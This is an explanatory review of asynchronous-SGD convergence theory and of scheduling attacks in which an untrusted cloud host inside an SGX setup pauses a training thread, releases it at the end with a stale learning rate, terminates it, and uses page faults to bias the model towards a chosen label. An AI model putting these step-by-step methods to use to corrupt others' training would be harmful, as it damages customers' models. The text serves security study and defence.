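# Training-time attacks that exploit nondeterminism and data races in parallel deep-learning training

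## Why the result of parallel training depends on timing

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that turn an input into a prediction, until the predictions fit a set of examples. Large models need so much computation that many threads, graphics processors (GPUs) or machines usually share the work. The final parameters can then depend on the order in which their contributions arrive, so two runs with the same code and data may produce slightly different models. This ordinarily just makes experiments harder to repeat, but it becomes a security problem when someone untrusted controls the order, as the operator of a rented cloud machine does. That person may be able to change the model without touching the data, code or memory. Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues (2020) named this attack asynchronous poisoning in *Game of Threads* and tried it on an image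 classifier. Few researchers have studied timing as a means of attack, and most of what explains its effects comes from work on making training faster or more repeatable.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Nearly all neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The method needs a loss function, which measures how badly the model predicts the label of an example. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter and gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. In one step the program draws B examples at random (the minibatch), averages their gradients into g, and moves the parameters θ a little way against it:

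θ ← θ − α · g

The factor α is the learning rate. An epoch is one pass through the training set. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. It has 50,000 training images, so an epoch with minibatches of 64 takes 782 steps. The program usually shuffles the examples before each epoch.

With a fixed α, the parameters never quite settle, because minibatch gradients differ from one another even at the best point and keep moving the model around it. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), *Advances in Asynchronous Parallel and Distributed Optimization* (Assran, Aytekin and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound on the leftover error that grows with both α and the variance of the gradients at the optimum. A smaller α reduces the error but slows training. Programs therefore start with a large α and cut it later, which is called learning-rate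 decay. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues started at 0.1 and divided by ten at epoch 150 and again at epoch 250, so a step after epoch 250 was a hundredth the size of an early one with the same gradient.

On a single processor that does its arithmetic in a fixed order, training is deterministic, meaning that the same data, settings and random seed give the same model.

### Waiting for the others, or not

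SGD is awkward to parallelise because every step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Synchronous training preserves this order. Each worker computes gradients on its part of the minibatch, using the same parameters θ, then waits at a barrier until the program has combined the results into one update. Apart from rounding differences, timing affects only how long the step takes. Faster workers sit idle until the slowest one finishes.

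In asynchronous SGD, each worker reads the current parameters, computes a gradient on its own minibatch, applies its update and starts again without waiting for the others. Other workers update the model while it computes, so it applies its gradient to parameters that differ from the ones it read. Staleness is the number of updates that other workers apply after a worker reads the parameters and before it applies its own update.

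A model with one parameter shows how timing changes the result. Let the loss be θ²/2, so that the gradient is θ and the best value is 0. With a starting value of θ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.8, two steps in sequence take θ from 1 to 0.2 and then to 0.04. Now suppose two workers both read θ = 1 before either writes. Each computes a step of 0.8, so θ goes from 1 to 0.2 and then to −0.6. Both workers calculate correctly, but the second step takes θ well past the optimum. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe this as taking too many steps in the right direction. They note that asynchronous training still converges because threads normally run at similar speeds, a condition that depends on the scheduler.

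The workers can share the model in two main ways. In a shared-memory system, they are threads or processes on one machine that can all access the parameters in memory. In a distributed system, a parameter server holds the model, and the workers fetch copies from it and send updates back over a network. A thread in shared memory may read a combination of parameter values that the memory never held. Suppose the parameters are [0, 0, 0] and one thread reads the first entry as 0. Another thread then changes the first entry to 1, and then the third. When the first thread reads the remaining entries, it ends up with [0, 0, 1], although the memory only ever held [0, 0, 0], [1, 0, 0] and [1, 0, 1]. Assran and colleagues call this an inconsistent view. A lock around the whole vector prevents it, but threads then have to wait their turn.

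How common asynchronous training is depends on the hardware. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Highly-Parallel Architectures* (Ma, Rusu and Torres, 2018) reported that most GPU systems trained synchronously, while CPU implementations favoured asynchronous training. The researchers also built an asynchronous GPU version. It completed each pass over the data faster than the CPU version but usually took longer to reach a good model because, even without an attacker, thousands of threads kept interfering with each other's updates.

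### Hogwild! and its assumptions

*HOGWILD!* (Niu, Recht and colleagues, 2011) made lock-free training respectable. Earlier parallel SGD schemes used locks or made processors take turns, and when a gradient is very fast to compute, this coordination takes longer than the computation itself. Hogwild! removes the locks. Each processor picks a training term at random, reads the parameters that the term involves, computes the gradient, and subtracts the result from those parameters one at a time. The addition to a single parameter is still atomic, meaning that the hardware carries out the read, the addition and the write as one indivisible operation. But nothing protects the parameter vector as a whole, so while one processor is working through its parameters, another may change some of them.

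Why does this not end in chaos? The answer in the paper is sparsity. In many of the problems that Niu and colleagues had in mind, one example concerns only a handful of parameters: a film rating involves the numbers for one viewer and one film. If two threads each change 10 parameters picked at random from a million, the chance that they touch a common one is about 1 in 10,000. Niu and colleagues measure sparsity with three quantities:

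- Ω is the largest number of parameters that any single term touches.
- Δ is the largest share of terms that touch any one parameter.
- ρ is the largest share of terms that overlap with any one term.

For the roughly 100 million Netflix ratings, Δ and ρ were both around 0.0025. Hogwild! finished 20 epochs on ten cores in 301 seconds, compared with 2,569 seconds for a scheme in which processors took turns, and the test errors were practically equal at 0.928 and 0.927. Hogwild! also ran about three times as fast as a serial program on a collection of Reuters news stories, which should have been a bad case for it because at least one feature occurred in every example (Δ = 1.0, ρ = 0.44).

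The convergence proof covers much less than these experiments. It requires every term of the loss to be convex, the whole loss to be strongly convex (with modulus c) and to have a gradient that changes no faster than a constant L allows, and the individual gradients never to exceed a size M. The lag between computing a gradient and using it must always stay at or below some number τ. To bring the expected loss within ε of its minimum, the step size must then be

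γ = ϑεc / (2LM²Ω · (1 + 6ρτ + 4τ²Ω√Δ))

with ϑ any number between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 the guarantee is the one for serial SGD. When τ is large the τ² term dominates, and a lag ten times as long calls for a step about a hundred times smaller. Niu and colleagues take τ to be proportional to the number of processors, and they recover nearly the serial rate while that number stays below the fourth root of the number of parameters, which is about 30 for a million parameters. The algorithm in the proof also differs from the one they ran. In the proof a processor computes a gradient and uses one randomly chosen component of it; in the experiments it used them all.

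The condition on τ matters most for security. It is reasonable if the operating system shares processor time evenly, but one that holds a thread back for an hour violates it. The step size was chosen beforehand for a modest lag, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a lag of tens of thousands of updates.

Niu and colleagues reduce the step size in rounds, and in the scheme they analyse, all threads wait for each other before each reduction. They mention that signalling the processors could replace the wait, but that different processors might then briefly use different step sizes. They neither built nor analysed that variant. The PyTorch program that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked does not make threads wait for each other before the step size is reduced.

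Later theory relaxed some of the conditions. *Taming the Wild* (De Sa, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) dropped the sparsity requirement for convex problems and replaced the hard limit on the lag with a limit on its expected value. Individual delays can be long, provided that one fixed probability distribution bounds them regardless of what happened earlier in the run. The paper also treats successive updates as independent and identically distributed, because threads sample their data separately. An attacker who can pause threads at will can violate the bound on delays. If he can also tell what each thread has drawn and uses that to choose which thread writes next, the updates are no longer independent.

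Some older results cover unbounded delays. According to Assran and colleagues, the concrete ones apply to a class of iterations that rarely includes the gradient methods used in machine learning, and they establish that the iterations eventually converge but not how long this takes.

The original theorem does not cover neural networks, since their loss is typically not convex and a gradient usually has a nonzero entry for nearly every parameter. People still train them this way, and PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, documents a Hogwild-style mode in which several processes share one set of parameters. The justification given in a thread on the library's forum, *Questions about using shared models*, is that many frameworks leave out locks because Hogwild! was shown to converge when updates are sparse. An image network's updates are mostly not sparse. The method still works when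 nobody interferes, as when the 18-layer network of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues reached over 90% accuracy. So the evidence that asynchronous training of deep networks is safe comes largely from experience with well-behaved schedulers, and it is weak evidence of safety under a hostile one.

### Races, stale gradients, rounding and seeds

"Nondeterministic" covers at least four different things in this literature, and a remedy for one often leaves the others alone.

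A data race, in the definition of Chen, Lin and Zhang (2023), in *Controlled Data Races in Enclaves*, occurs when two threads access the same memory location, nothing constrains the order of the two accesses, and at least one of them is a write. Take a parameter at 1.0 from which thread A wants to subtract 0.1 and thread B 0.2. If both updates survive, the result is 0.7. Without atomic addition the following can happen:

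| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Value in memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | reads 1.0 | | 1.0 |
| 2 | | reads 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | writes 0.9 | | 0.9 |
| 4 | | writes 0.8 | 0.8 |

A's update has vanished. If B writes before A, the result is 0.9 and B's update is the one that vanishes.

Atomic addition restores 0.7 in either order, but it does not prevent staleness. B may have computed its 0.2 from the parameters of a thousand updates ago, and the hardware will still add it. *Game of Threads* describes its attacks as influencing data races, which is a little loose by the strict definition, because the damage comes from late updates that use an old learning rate or an old gradient. A paused thread would do the same harm even if it finally updated each parameter with a single atomic write.

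A reduction combines many numbers into one, usually by adding them, and rounding can make the result depend on the order. Training uses many such sums, for example to average the gradients of a minibatch. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping can change the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because representable numbers near a hundred million are 8 apart and the added 1 is lost in rounding. Grouping the same numbers as 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. In practice, the differences are usually in the last few digits, although training can amplify them.

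Here too, an atomic operation solves only part of the problem. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) point out in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* that a GPU's atomicAdd instruction avoids the race, so every term is added exactly once, but the order of the additions still depends on what happens at run time. The sum can therefore differ between runs.

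Timing affects the order of only some additions on a GPU. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) covers the running of trained models, where the software and the input shapes fixed the order almost everywhere. The only real nondeterminism in its experiments came from a few routines that used atomicAdd, which left the order to the GPU's scheduler. Training adds a backward pass, which computes the gradients, and nondeterminism is more common there. PyTorch has four implementations of attention, the central operation of language models. Its *Reproducibility* (2026) describes the forward pass of all four as deterministic, but the backward pass of three as nondeterministic by default. A setting makes the backward pass deterministic for two of those three. Timing can also determine which algorithm runs. For convolutions, a common operation in image networks,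 a library may time several algorithms and keep the fastest, so timing noise can lead it to choose a different algorithm on the next run, possibly with a different order of additions.

Training programs also draw random numbers on purpose, to set the initial parameters and shuffle the examples. A seed determines the whole sequence of draws, so two runs with the same seed can start from the same parameters and visit the same examples. PyTorch has separate settings for seeds and nondeterministic algorithms, which makes sense because a fixed seed does not control the order in which asynchronous threads finish or the order in which atomicAdd processes its terms. A public seed can also help an attacker, who can use it to work out in advance which examples will make up each minibatch.

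### What an enclave leaves to the operating system

A cloud host that can write to its customer's memory has little use for scheduling attacks, since it could overwrite the parameters directly. These attacks become relevant when something prevents that. In *Game of Threads*, the obstacle is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from all other software on the machine. The best-studied example is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). In *Intel SGX Explained*, Costan and Devadas write that SGX aims to provide integrity and confidentiality on a computer where all privileged software, including the operating system, may be malicious. According to *SmashEx* (2021), only the hardware and the software inside the enclave are trusted, and the hardware blocks all other software from accessing enclave memory. A procedure called attestation lets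 the customer check that the expected code has started on the expected data.

In a training job, this prevents the host from swapping training images unnoticed or editing the parameters or the learning rate. The host can still decide when each thread runs.

That gap follows from the design. An operating system has to divide its processors among many programs, and its scheduler pauses and resumes an enclave's threads as it would those of any other process. With SGX, the host also creates each thread outside the enclave and then binds it to a slot inside. Chen and colleagues explain this as a way of keeping the trusted software small, because the customer must trust all system code inside the enclave. Some designs move part of this work into the enclave. *SGX-LKL* (2019) describes a system that switches between application threads and handles their locks inside the enclave, on top of a fixed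 number of host threads. This hides the individual application threads from the host, but the host still runs or suspends the host threads underneath.

Chen and colleagues explain that a malicious operating system can use timers or page faults to interrupt an enclave, down to single instructions, and so hold two threads at exactly the points it wants. The page faults also reveal which pages of memory the enclave is accessing. Their detection tool reported 1,780 data races in four SGX development kits and eight open-source projects. Those races are programming errors that can be fixed with locks. Asynchronous SGD is a harder case because it was deliberately designed without locks, and every possible order of updates counts as a correct execution. An enclave can therefore certify that the right program ran on the right data even though the host chose among the many outcomes the program allows.

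### What to ask of each attack

Published attacks make such different assumptions that a figure for lost accuracy means little unless the reader knows what the attacker controls. An attacker may be able to pause threads on one machine, or to control the delivery of messages between machines, the order of the training examples, or the order of additions inside a GPU. It also matters how many workers the attacker can delay, for how long, and whether the attacker can choose when training ends, since Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that honest updates may gradually repair a damaged model if training continues.

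An attacker who can see only that a thread is running can delay it, but without knowing what data it holds. If the seed is public, or if page faults reveal which images a worker is reading, the attacker can time the delay according to the worker's data, provided he also knows the labels or can at least tell them apart.

An attacker may only want to slow training down and make it more expensive. An indiscriminate attack lowers the finished model's overall accuracy. A focused attack also pushes the model's predictions towards a label the attacker chooses, for instance so that a filter passes spam as legitimate mail. The attacker generally needs to know something about the training examples used to compute the delayed update to do this.

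## How much one delayed gradient can undo

An attacker who controls only the schedule can delay a correct gradient until it no longer suits the model, but cannot forge one. *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory* (Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov, 2018) is a purely theoretical analysis of how much this can slow SGD. Its attacker, a scheduling adversary, decides when each thread runs and tries to keep the parameters away from the optimum, without aiming for any particular wrong model.

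### The scheduler as an adversary

Alistarh and colleagues consider lock-free training in shared memory, as in Hogwild!, with n threads that use atomic reads and fetch-and-add, an atomic addition that also returns the old value. They assume sequentially consistent memory, in which every thread can see a write as soon as it happens. With plain writes instead of fetch-and-add, a thread that woke after a long pause could overwrite everything the other threads had done during the pause.

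The adversary knows the algorithm and sees every random draw, including which examples the threads have picked, before choosing which thread runs next. It can also permanently stop up to n − 1 threads. Theorists call this a strong or adaptive adversary, as opposed to an oblivious one, which has to fix the schedule without seeing the draws. The paper's measure of delay, τ_max, is the largest number of iterations that can overlap with any single iteration. In principle, only the length of the run limits it.

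The conditions on the loss are much like those of the Hogwild! theorem, except that M² now bounds only the expected squared size of the gradients. Even this bound cannot hold everywhere, because a strongly convex loss keeps getting steeper away from its minimum. *Elastic Consistency* (Nadiradze, Markov and colleagues, 2020) therefore confines the parameters to a bounded region.

### Two threads on a parabola

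The one-parameter loss from the earlier example, f(x) = x²/2, is enough to prove the lower bound. A thread that reads x gets the noisy gradient x − u, where u is random with mean 0 and variance σ². Without noise, each ordinary step multiplies x by 1 − α.

Two threads start at x₀ and both compute a gradient there. The adversary pauses the second thread and lets the first run for τ steps, which brings the parameter to (1 − α)^τ · x₀. Then it wakes the second thread, which subtracts α · x₀:

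x = ((1 − α)^τ − α) · x₀

With α = 0.1 and τ = 100, the first thread reduces x to about 0.00003 · x₀. The stale update then moves x to about −0.1 · x₀, which is as far from zero as x was after 22 steps, undoing the progress of the other 78.

A stale gradient is not always harmful. It still points towards the minimum until x gets there, and it leaves the model worse off only once (1 − α)^τ has fallen below α/2. This takes 29 steps at α = 0.1 and 528 at α = 0.01. After 100 steps at the smaller learning rate, x is at 0.37 · x₀ and the late update helps a little.

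Beyond that point the distance after the release is at least (α/2) · |x₀|. Alistarh and colleagues compare τ with the number of ordinary steps that would reach this distance, and obtain the slowdown

τ · log(1 − α) / log(α/2)

The slowdown is about 3.5 in the example and 35 for a delay of 1,000. These figures assume a distance of α/2, but the actual distance is nearer α, so the true ratio in the example is about 4.6. Under the theorem, the algorithm converges τ_max times slower, which is right about the linear growth but leaves out the constant. At α = 0.1, each extra step of delay adds only about 0.035 to the slowdown.

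The calculation also sets the noise to zero. With noise, an ordinary run at α = 0.1 keeps fluctuating around the minimum with a standard deviation of about 0.23σ instead of settling at 0.00003 · x₀. The shift of 0.1 · x₀ exceeds that standard deviation only if training started more than about 2.3σ from the minimum. So the attack works best with a gradient from early in training, when the model was still far from the minimum.

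If the adversary repeats the attack, each round of 101 updates still cuts the distance to the minimum to about a tenth, so two threads slow training but do not stop it. More threads can prevent convergence. The paper does not work out this case, but the same arithmetic applies. If k paused threads all hold gradients from x₀, releasing them gives ((1 − α)^τ − kα) · x₀. At α = 0.1, ten paused threads leave the model as far from the minimum as it started, on the other side. Twenty leave it twice as far away, and repeating the round increases the distance without limit.

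### A smaller learning rate as protection

The adversary can delay some iterations enormously, but not many, because a thread can have only one iteration in progress at a time. If Kn iterations start during a stretch of the run, for some number K, then fewer than n of the iterations that finish in that stretch can each have overlapped with more than Kn others. Otherwise, some thread would have finished two of them, and the second would have had to start and end within the stretch, where there are not enough other iterations for it to overlap with.

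Alistarh and colleagues use this to count how many later iterations can miss a given update. The count is at most Kn + τ_max/K, and the best choice of K makes it 2√(τ_max · n). With ten threads and a maximum delay of 10,000, that is 632 iterations. Their convergence theorem then sets the learning rate to

α = cεϑ / (M² + 4LM · √(ε · d · τ_max · n))

Here d is the number of parameters, ε is the squared distance from the optimum that counts as success, and ϑ is a constant of at most 1. As in the Hogwild! theorem, c is the strong convexity and L limits how fast gradients change. The probability that T steps never bring the model within the target distance is then at most

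(M² + 4LM · √(ε · d · τ_max · n)) / (c²εϑT)

times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the starting distance. Where the delay term dominates, a delay ten times as long calls for a learning rate about three times smaller. In the Hogwild! theorem it was about a hundred times smaller, and De Sa and colleagues, whose proof method the paper extends, had a term that grew in proportion to the expected delay. The new bound has a price in √d, however, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters. The paper argues that gradients are often sparse in practice, so that the effective d is low, but this does not help much with an image network.

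The linear lower bound and the square-root upper bound are consistent because they apply to different learning rates. For the lower bound, α is fixed first and the delay then grows until the stale gradient does harm. For the upper bound, α is chosen with τ_max already known. For the same parabola without noise, with x₀ = 1, M = 1 and a target distance of 0.1, the formula gives α ≈ 0.0015 for two threads and a maximum delay of 100. At that learning rate, a stale gradient becomes harmful only after a delay of about 4,800 steps, far longer than the maximum of 100.

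This protection slows training even when nobody attacks. At α = 0.0015 the model needs about 1,530 steps to reach the target, compared with 22 at α = 0.1. The protection also requires knowing τ_max in advance, which is impossible for the user of a hostile operating system unless something else caps the staleness.

The theorem also guarantees only that the model enters the target region at some point, not that it stays there. On the parabola, the model had entered the region long before the stale gradient arrived. To keep it there, Alistarh and colleagues divide training into epochs (here fixed numbers of steps, not passes over the data) and halve the learning rate after each. A thread may apply a gradient only in the epoch in which the gradient was computed. The program can enforce this with an epoch counter that the thread checks in the same atomic operation as its write, or with a separate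 copy of the model for each epoch. At most n − 1 gradients can be pending at once, so a late release moves the model by no more than about αnM, and the halving continues until this bound is small enough. The paper only sketches the proof.

Ordinary learning-rate decay has no rule against applying a gradient from an earlier epoch, so a thread paused early in training can apply its old gradient near the end, at the old, higher learning rate.

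### Neural networks

Like the Hogwild! theorem, these results do not cover neural networks. Later analyses cover non-convex losses but show only that training reaches points where the gradient is small, which need not be near the best model. In *Taming Convergence for Asynchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent with Unbounded Delay*, Zhang, Liu and Zhu (2018) proved convergence in this sense even for unbounded delays. In *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning*, Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi (2022) found a delay term proportional to √(τ_C · τ_max) for a constant learning rate, where τ_C is the number of workers computing at once. This is the same square root as before, but the result does not assume convexity.

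Koloskova and colleagues discuss the schedule used in the two-thread attack, but as bad luck. One worker is fast, and the other returns its gradient only at the last step. Bounds that use the maximum delay guarantee nothing useful in this case, while their bound still allows any desired accuracy if the run is long enough.

The guarantee is reassuring about slow machines but much less so about attackers, because it concerns the average squared gradient over the whole run, and the customer receives the last model. In the parabola example, the squared gradients along the way add up to about 5.26 · x₀². The late release adds 0.01 · x₀² to that sum, which hardly changes the average, but it leaves the final model almost 4,000 times farther from the minimum than one step earlier.

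Several of these papers also change the algorithm so that a very late gradient counts for less. Koloskova and colleagues either drop a gradient whose delay τ exceeds τ_C or give it a learning rate below 1/(4Lτ). On the parabola, this caps the stale step at 0.0025 · x₀ instead of 0.1 · x₀. Picky SGD, introduced in *Asynchronous Stochastic Optimization Robust to Arbitrary Delays* (Cohen, Daniely and colleagues, 2021), uses distance instead of time, skipping a gradient if the parameters have moved too far since the worker read them. Its guarantee depends on the average delay, but it covers only the existence of some model along the way with a small gradient, with probability at least one half per run. *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* (Maranjyan, 2025) shows that selectively discarding stale gradients can give the best possible training time when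 all workers draw on the same data. Maranjyan studies workers of unequal speed, and he notes that most large-scale training is still synchronous.

### An adversary who sees the data

Cohen and colleagues let an adversary choose the delays, but only independently of the random draws. Nadiradze and colleagues make the same restriction in a framework that covers non-convex losses. The later theory therefore extends to neural networks but no longer covers the adaptive adversary studied in 2018. It excludes an attacker who knows the seed or who tracks page faults to see which images a thread is reading.

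The 2018 proof may not fully handle an adversary who has seen the samples. It numbers iterations by the order in which they first write to memory, then treats the gradient of iteration t as a fresh random sample. But this adversary can decide which sample comes next. *ASAGA* (2016) had already raised a related problem: numbering by writes tacitly assumes that computing time does not depend on the example. Alistarh and colleagues do not discuss this in their proof. The bound may still hold, since the adversary can hold back only n − 1 gradients at a time, but the published argument seems to have a gap.

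In *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays*, Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues (2022) number each gradient by the parameters its worker received before drawing an example. They compare the real model with an imaginary one that has already absorbed every gradient still in progress. With M workers (a different M from the one above), the two models differ by M − 1 gradients, however old. The bounds therefore depend on the number of workers and not on the delays. For learning rates that shrink with delay, they require delays to be independent of the data, and note that this can fail when inputs vary in length. Their theorems for a constant learning rate and gradients of limited size do not list that condition, so the theorems may hold against an attacker who sees the samples, although they do not claim this. Here too, the guarantee is for an average over the run.

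### Choosing where the model ends up

A guarantee of small gradients does little to stop an attacker who wants a particular wrong model. A neural network has many parameter settings with small gradients, and they can give different predictions for the same image. Training could therefore satisfy every theorem above and still end at the setting the attacker prefers.

The closest work to a theory of steering concerns workers that hold different data. Suppose one worker's loss is (x − 1)²/2 and the other's is (x + 1)²/2. Their average has its minimum at 0. If the scheduler lets the first worker make three of every four updates, a model trained with a small learning rate ends up near 0.5 instead. Other proportions can move it to any point between −1 and 1. Koloskova and colleagues warn that their delay-dependent learning rates have this effect, because they favour fast workers and so make training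 converge to the "wrong objective". They avoid it by keeping the learning rate constant and having the server choose at random which worker gets the next task.

For ordinary asynchronous SGD, Mishchenko and colleagues prove convergence only up to an error that depends on how much the workers' gradients differ, and they argue that some such error is unavoidable. The error disappears if every worker draws from the same data and the delays are independent of what each worker has drawn. An attacker who can tell which examples a thread holds can break this independence by pausing threads according to the labels of those examples.

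## Releasing a paused thread at the end of training

The scheduling adversary in the 2018 analysis only tries to slow training down, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call denial of service. Their own attacks aim for a run that ends normally but gives the customer a bad model. In the simplest one, the host pauses one worker early in training, waits until the others have finished, and then lets the paused worker make a few updates with the learning rate it had when it stopped.

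### The customer and the host

In the paper's scenario, a customer sends an untrained model and a training set to a cloud company, which trains the model on a machine shared with other customers. The training code is public, but the data and the finished parameters are private. The customer doesn't trust the company with them, so the job runs in an SGX enclave, using asynchronous SGD for speed. Chiron, a research system for private training in the cloud, already worked roughly like this, with each enclave acting as one worker. Commercial enclaves existed only for CPUs at the time, so the attack applies to training on CPUs.

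The attacker controls the operating system and all other privileged software. The enclave blocks his access to the data and the model, but he can pause, resume or end any thread. He can also see when threads start and finish, which system calls they make, and the memory accesses that page faults reveal.

The attacker needs the page faults to push the model towards a particular label. For the indiscriminate attack, he can ignore the data. He only needs to pause a worker, notice when the others are done, and end the paused worker after its last update.

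### An attack that needs no bug

*AsyncShock* (Weichbrodt, Kurmus and colleagues, 2016) had already used scheduling attacks on enclaves against programs that contained synchronisation errors. In one example, a thread frees a block of memory and clears its pointer to that block in the next statement. If a second thread runs between the two statements, it finds a pointer that looks valid and uses memory that has already been freed. The gap is so short that the second thread never ran during it in a million ordinary runs of the program.

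The researchers' tool, also called AsyncShock, uses page faults to stop the thread in this gap. It first removes the access permissions from the memory page that contains the code for freeing memory, so the thread faults when it gets there. The tool then restores those permissions and removes those of the page with the calling function. The next fault occurs when the memory is free but the pointer is still in place. The tool then stops the thread and lets the other one run. This worked in all of 100,000 runs, on both a desktop and a server, and let the attacker redirect the enclave to a function of the attacker's choice. For a bug that is harder to exploit, in which a value changes between a check and its use, the success rate reached about 99.99% with a well-chosen delay.

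A programmer can correct such errors, but the training program in *Game of Threads* works as its designers intended. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues see this as the main difference from the earlier attack, and they believe theirs is the first to compromise the integrity of a whole class of bug-free programs inside an enclave. *SIGY* (2024), a later paper on attacking SGX, overlooks this difference and lists both attacks as exploits of synchronisation bugs.

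The attack on training also needs much less precise timing. AsyncShock has to stop a thread between two particular statements, but a host that wants a worker with an old learning rate can stop that worker at any time in the first 150 epochs.

### A learning rate a hundred times too large

Each worker in the attacked program runs its own training loop, with its own epoch counter and learning rate. A worker that the host pauses before epoch 150 therefore keeps the initial rate of 0.1. The other workers' rates have dropped to 0.001 by the time they finish, so the paused worker's next update is 100 times as large as theirs would be for the same gradient.

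The attack works only if each worker stores its own learning rate and does not wait for the others between epochs. Chiron stores the learning rate on each worker to reduce the central server's work, but many other systems keep it on the server. According to the paper, workers in large asynchronous systems commonly start the next epoch without waiting for the others.

A step 100 times as large may do little harm to a well-trained network. With the usual classification loss, the gradient depends on the gap between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct ones. A well-trained network classifies most of its training pictures confidently and correctly, so their gradients are small. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attribute the damage to overshooting the minimum.

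The parabola from the earlier sections shows when this happens, once it has an adjustable steepness h. Let the loss be h·x²/2. The gradient is then h·x, and a step with learning rate α multiplies x by

1 − αh

The step brings x closer to the minimum only if αh is below 2, so h must be below 2,000 when α = 0.001 and below 20 when α = 0.1. Late in training, the model may therefore settle in a valley that is too narrow for the early learning rate. If h = 100, an honest worker's step multiplies x by 0.9, while the paused worker's step multiplies it by −9, and three such steps multiply it by −729.

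A network's loss is not a parabola, and the paper reports no measurements of steepness, but the calculation fits the paper's finding that more malicious updates do more damage. It also shows how this attack differs from the two-thread attack in the 2018 analysis, where the learning rate stayed the same and the harm came from an old gradient. In this attack, the worker can do harm even with a gradient computed from the current parameters, because its learning rate is out of date.

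The gradient used in a worker's first update after release depends on where the worker was paused. If it was paused before reading the parameters, it computes a fresh gradient when it resumes. If it was paused after computing the gradient but before applying it, the first update combines the old learning rate with a gradient from a poorly trained early model. The PyTorch experiments covered only fresh gradients, because the attacking thread started from a converged model.

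### Why the attack has to come last

If the honest workers keep training after a malicious update, they usually repair the damage. The loss jumps and then gradually falls again, although a large enough update can make it diverge permanently. In the parabola with h = 100, undoing one malicious update takes 21 honest steps at a learning rate of 0.001, and undoing three takes 63. Even 63 steps are less than a tenth of an epoch with minibatches of 64, but a real network might need much longer. The paper illustrates the recovery with a sketch and gives no measured times.

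A main process starts the workers and waits for all of them to finish before it passes on the trained model. The host can therefore hold the attacking worker back until every honest worker has finished, without having to predict when that will be.

By then, only the attacking worker is left. If the host let it continue, it would probably repair the model, because it was paused before epoch 150 and still has more than 200 epochs to run, including both reductions of the learning rate. The host therefore uses SIGTERM, the standard Linux signal that asks a process to terminate, to end the worker right after its last malicious update. The main process detects that no workers remain and treats training as complete. PyTorch prints a warning about a leaked semaphore (a small object that processes use to coordinate), but the host can suppress it.

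Inside an enclave, this last step works only if the training program exits cleanly when it loses a worker. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues assume that it does, as large systems such as Microsoft's Project Adam tolerate failed workers. If the program treated a lost worker as a failed run, the customer would get no model, and the attack would be only a denial of service.

The customer may also notice a bad model. In the enclave prototype's design, the main process tests the network's accuracy after the last worker ends, and a model whose accuracy has fallen from 93% to 20% would fail any such test. The customer could then train again elsewhere, having lost time and money. A drop of a few points could pass for an unlucky run. The attacker can aim for a drop that small by making a single update, but has little control over how much damage it does.

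### The measured loss of accuracy

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PyTorch's Hogwild example, using minibatches of 32 to 128 images. They attacked at epoch 350, 100 epochs after the last learning-rate reduction. Before the attack, the network correctly classified more than 90% of the 10,000 validation images held out from training, whatever the minibatch size.

The attack depends on a falling learning rate, which the original PyTorch example lacked, so the researchers added one with the library's standard tool. This was their only change to the training code, and a reasonable one, since people normally train such networks this way.

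The main result is a plot of one run, which the paper calls representative, in which a single thread makes up to three malicious updates. Accuracy falls after the attack begins and falls further as the updates accumulate. The text gives no percentages for individual updates and no spread over repeated runs, but it does report that ResNet-18 usually needed several updates to diverge fully. The researchers stopped plotting a run once its accuracy fell below 15%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten labels.

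The plot also shows how often the model predicted each label. An undamaged model predicts every label about 10% of the time. The attack made some labels more frequent and others rarer, and which ones changed was random.

The paper reports that LeNet-5, a smaller and older network, was easier to damage and needed fewer updates, but it doesn't show the results. It also reports, again without showing results, that the attacks work with Adam, a training method that scales each parameter's step separately.

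An earlier version of the work has the only published figures for a single malicious update. In its abstract, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 6 to 60% in experiments with ResNet and a LeNet-style network. They do not give separate figures for the two networks. Since the smaller LeNet-style network was more fragile, the 60% may well come from it, and one update to ResNet-18 may reduce accuracy much less.

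This evidence suggests that a few steps at a learning rate of 0.1 can badly damage a ResNet-18 that has settled at a rate of 0.001, but it is unclear how much damage to expect from one, two or three steps.

### Scheduling in the enclave, training outside it

No public system for asynchronous training in SGX existed at the time, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues split the attack into two experiments, one in a real enclave but without real training, and the other on real training outside an enclave.

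The enclave experiment used a C program running on an Intel Core i7-6700K processor. The program creates a network with random parameters in the enclave's protected memory. This memory was too small for the training set, so the pictures stay outside, each with a signed hash that lets the enclave detect any change. Several threads then draw minibatches and copy the pictures into the enclave, following the same order of operations as the PyTorch program. The threads compute no gradients, so the program never produces a useful model.

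The attack ran in a modified part of the Linux kernel that handles page faults:

1. The handler stops every worker except one when it first touches the model.
2. It lets the remaining worker draw minibatches and counts the page faults on pictures with the target label.
3. When a minibatch contains enough of these pictures, the handler holds this worker and resumes the others.
4. After the others have ended, it releases the worker for its update and then terminates it.

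This is the label-biasing version of the attack. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that it also validates the indiscriminate version "by extension". Their argument is convincing for the attack with an old learning rate, because the host performs the same pause, release and termination and can skip the counting.

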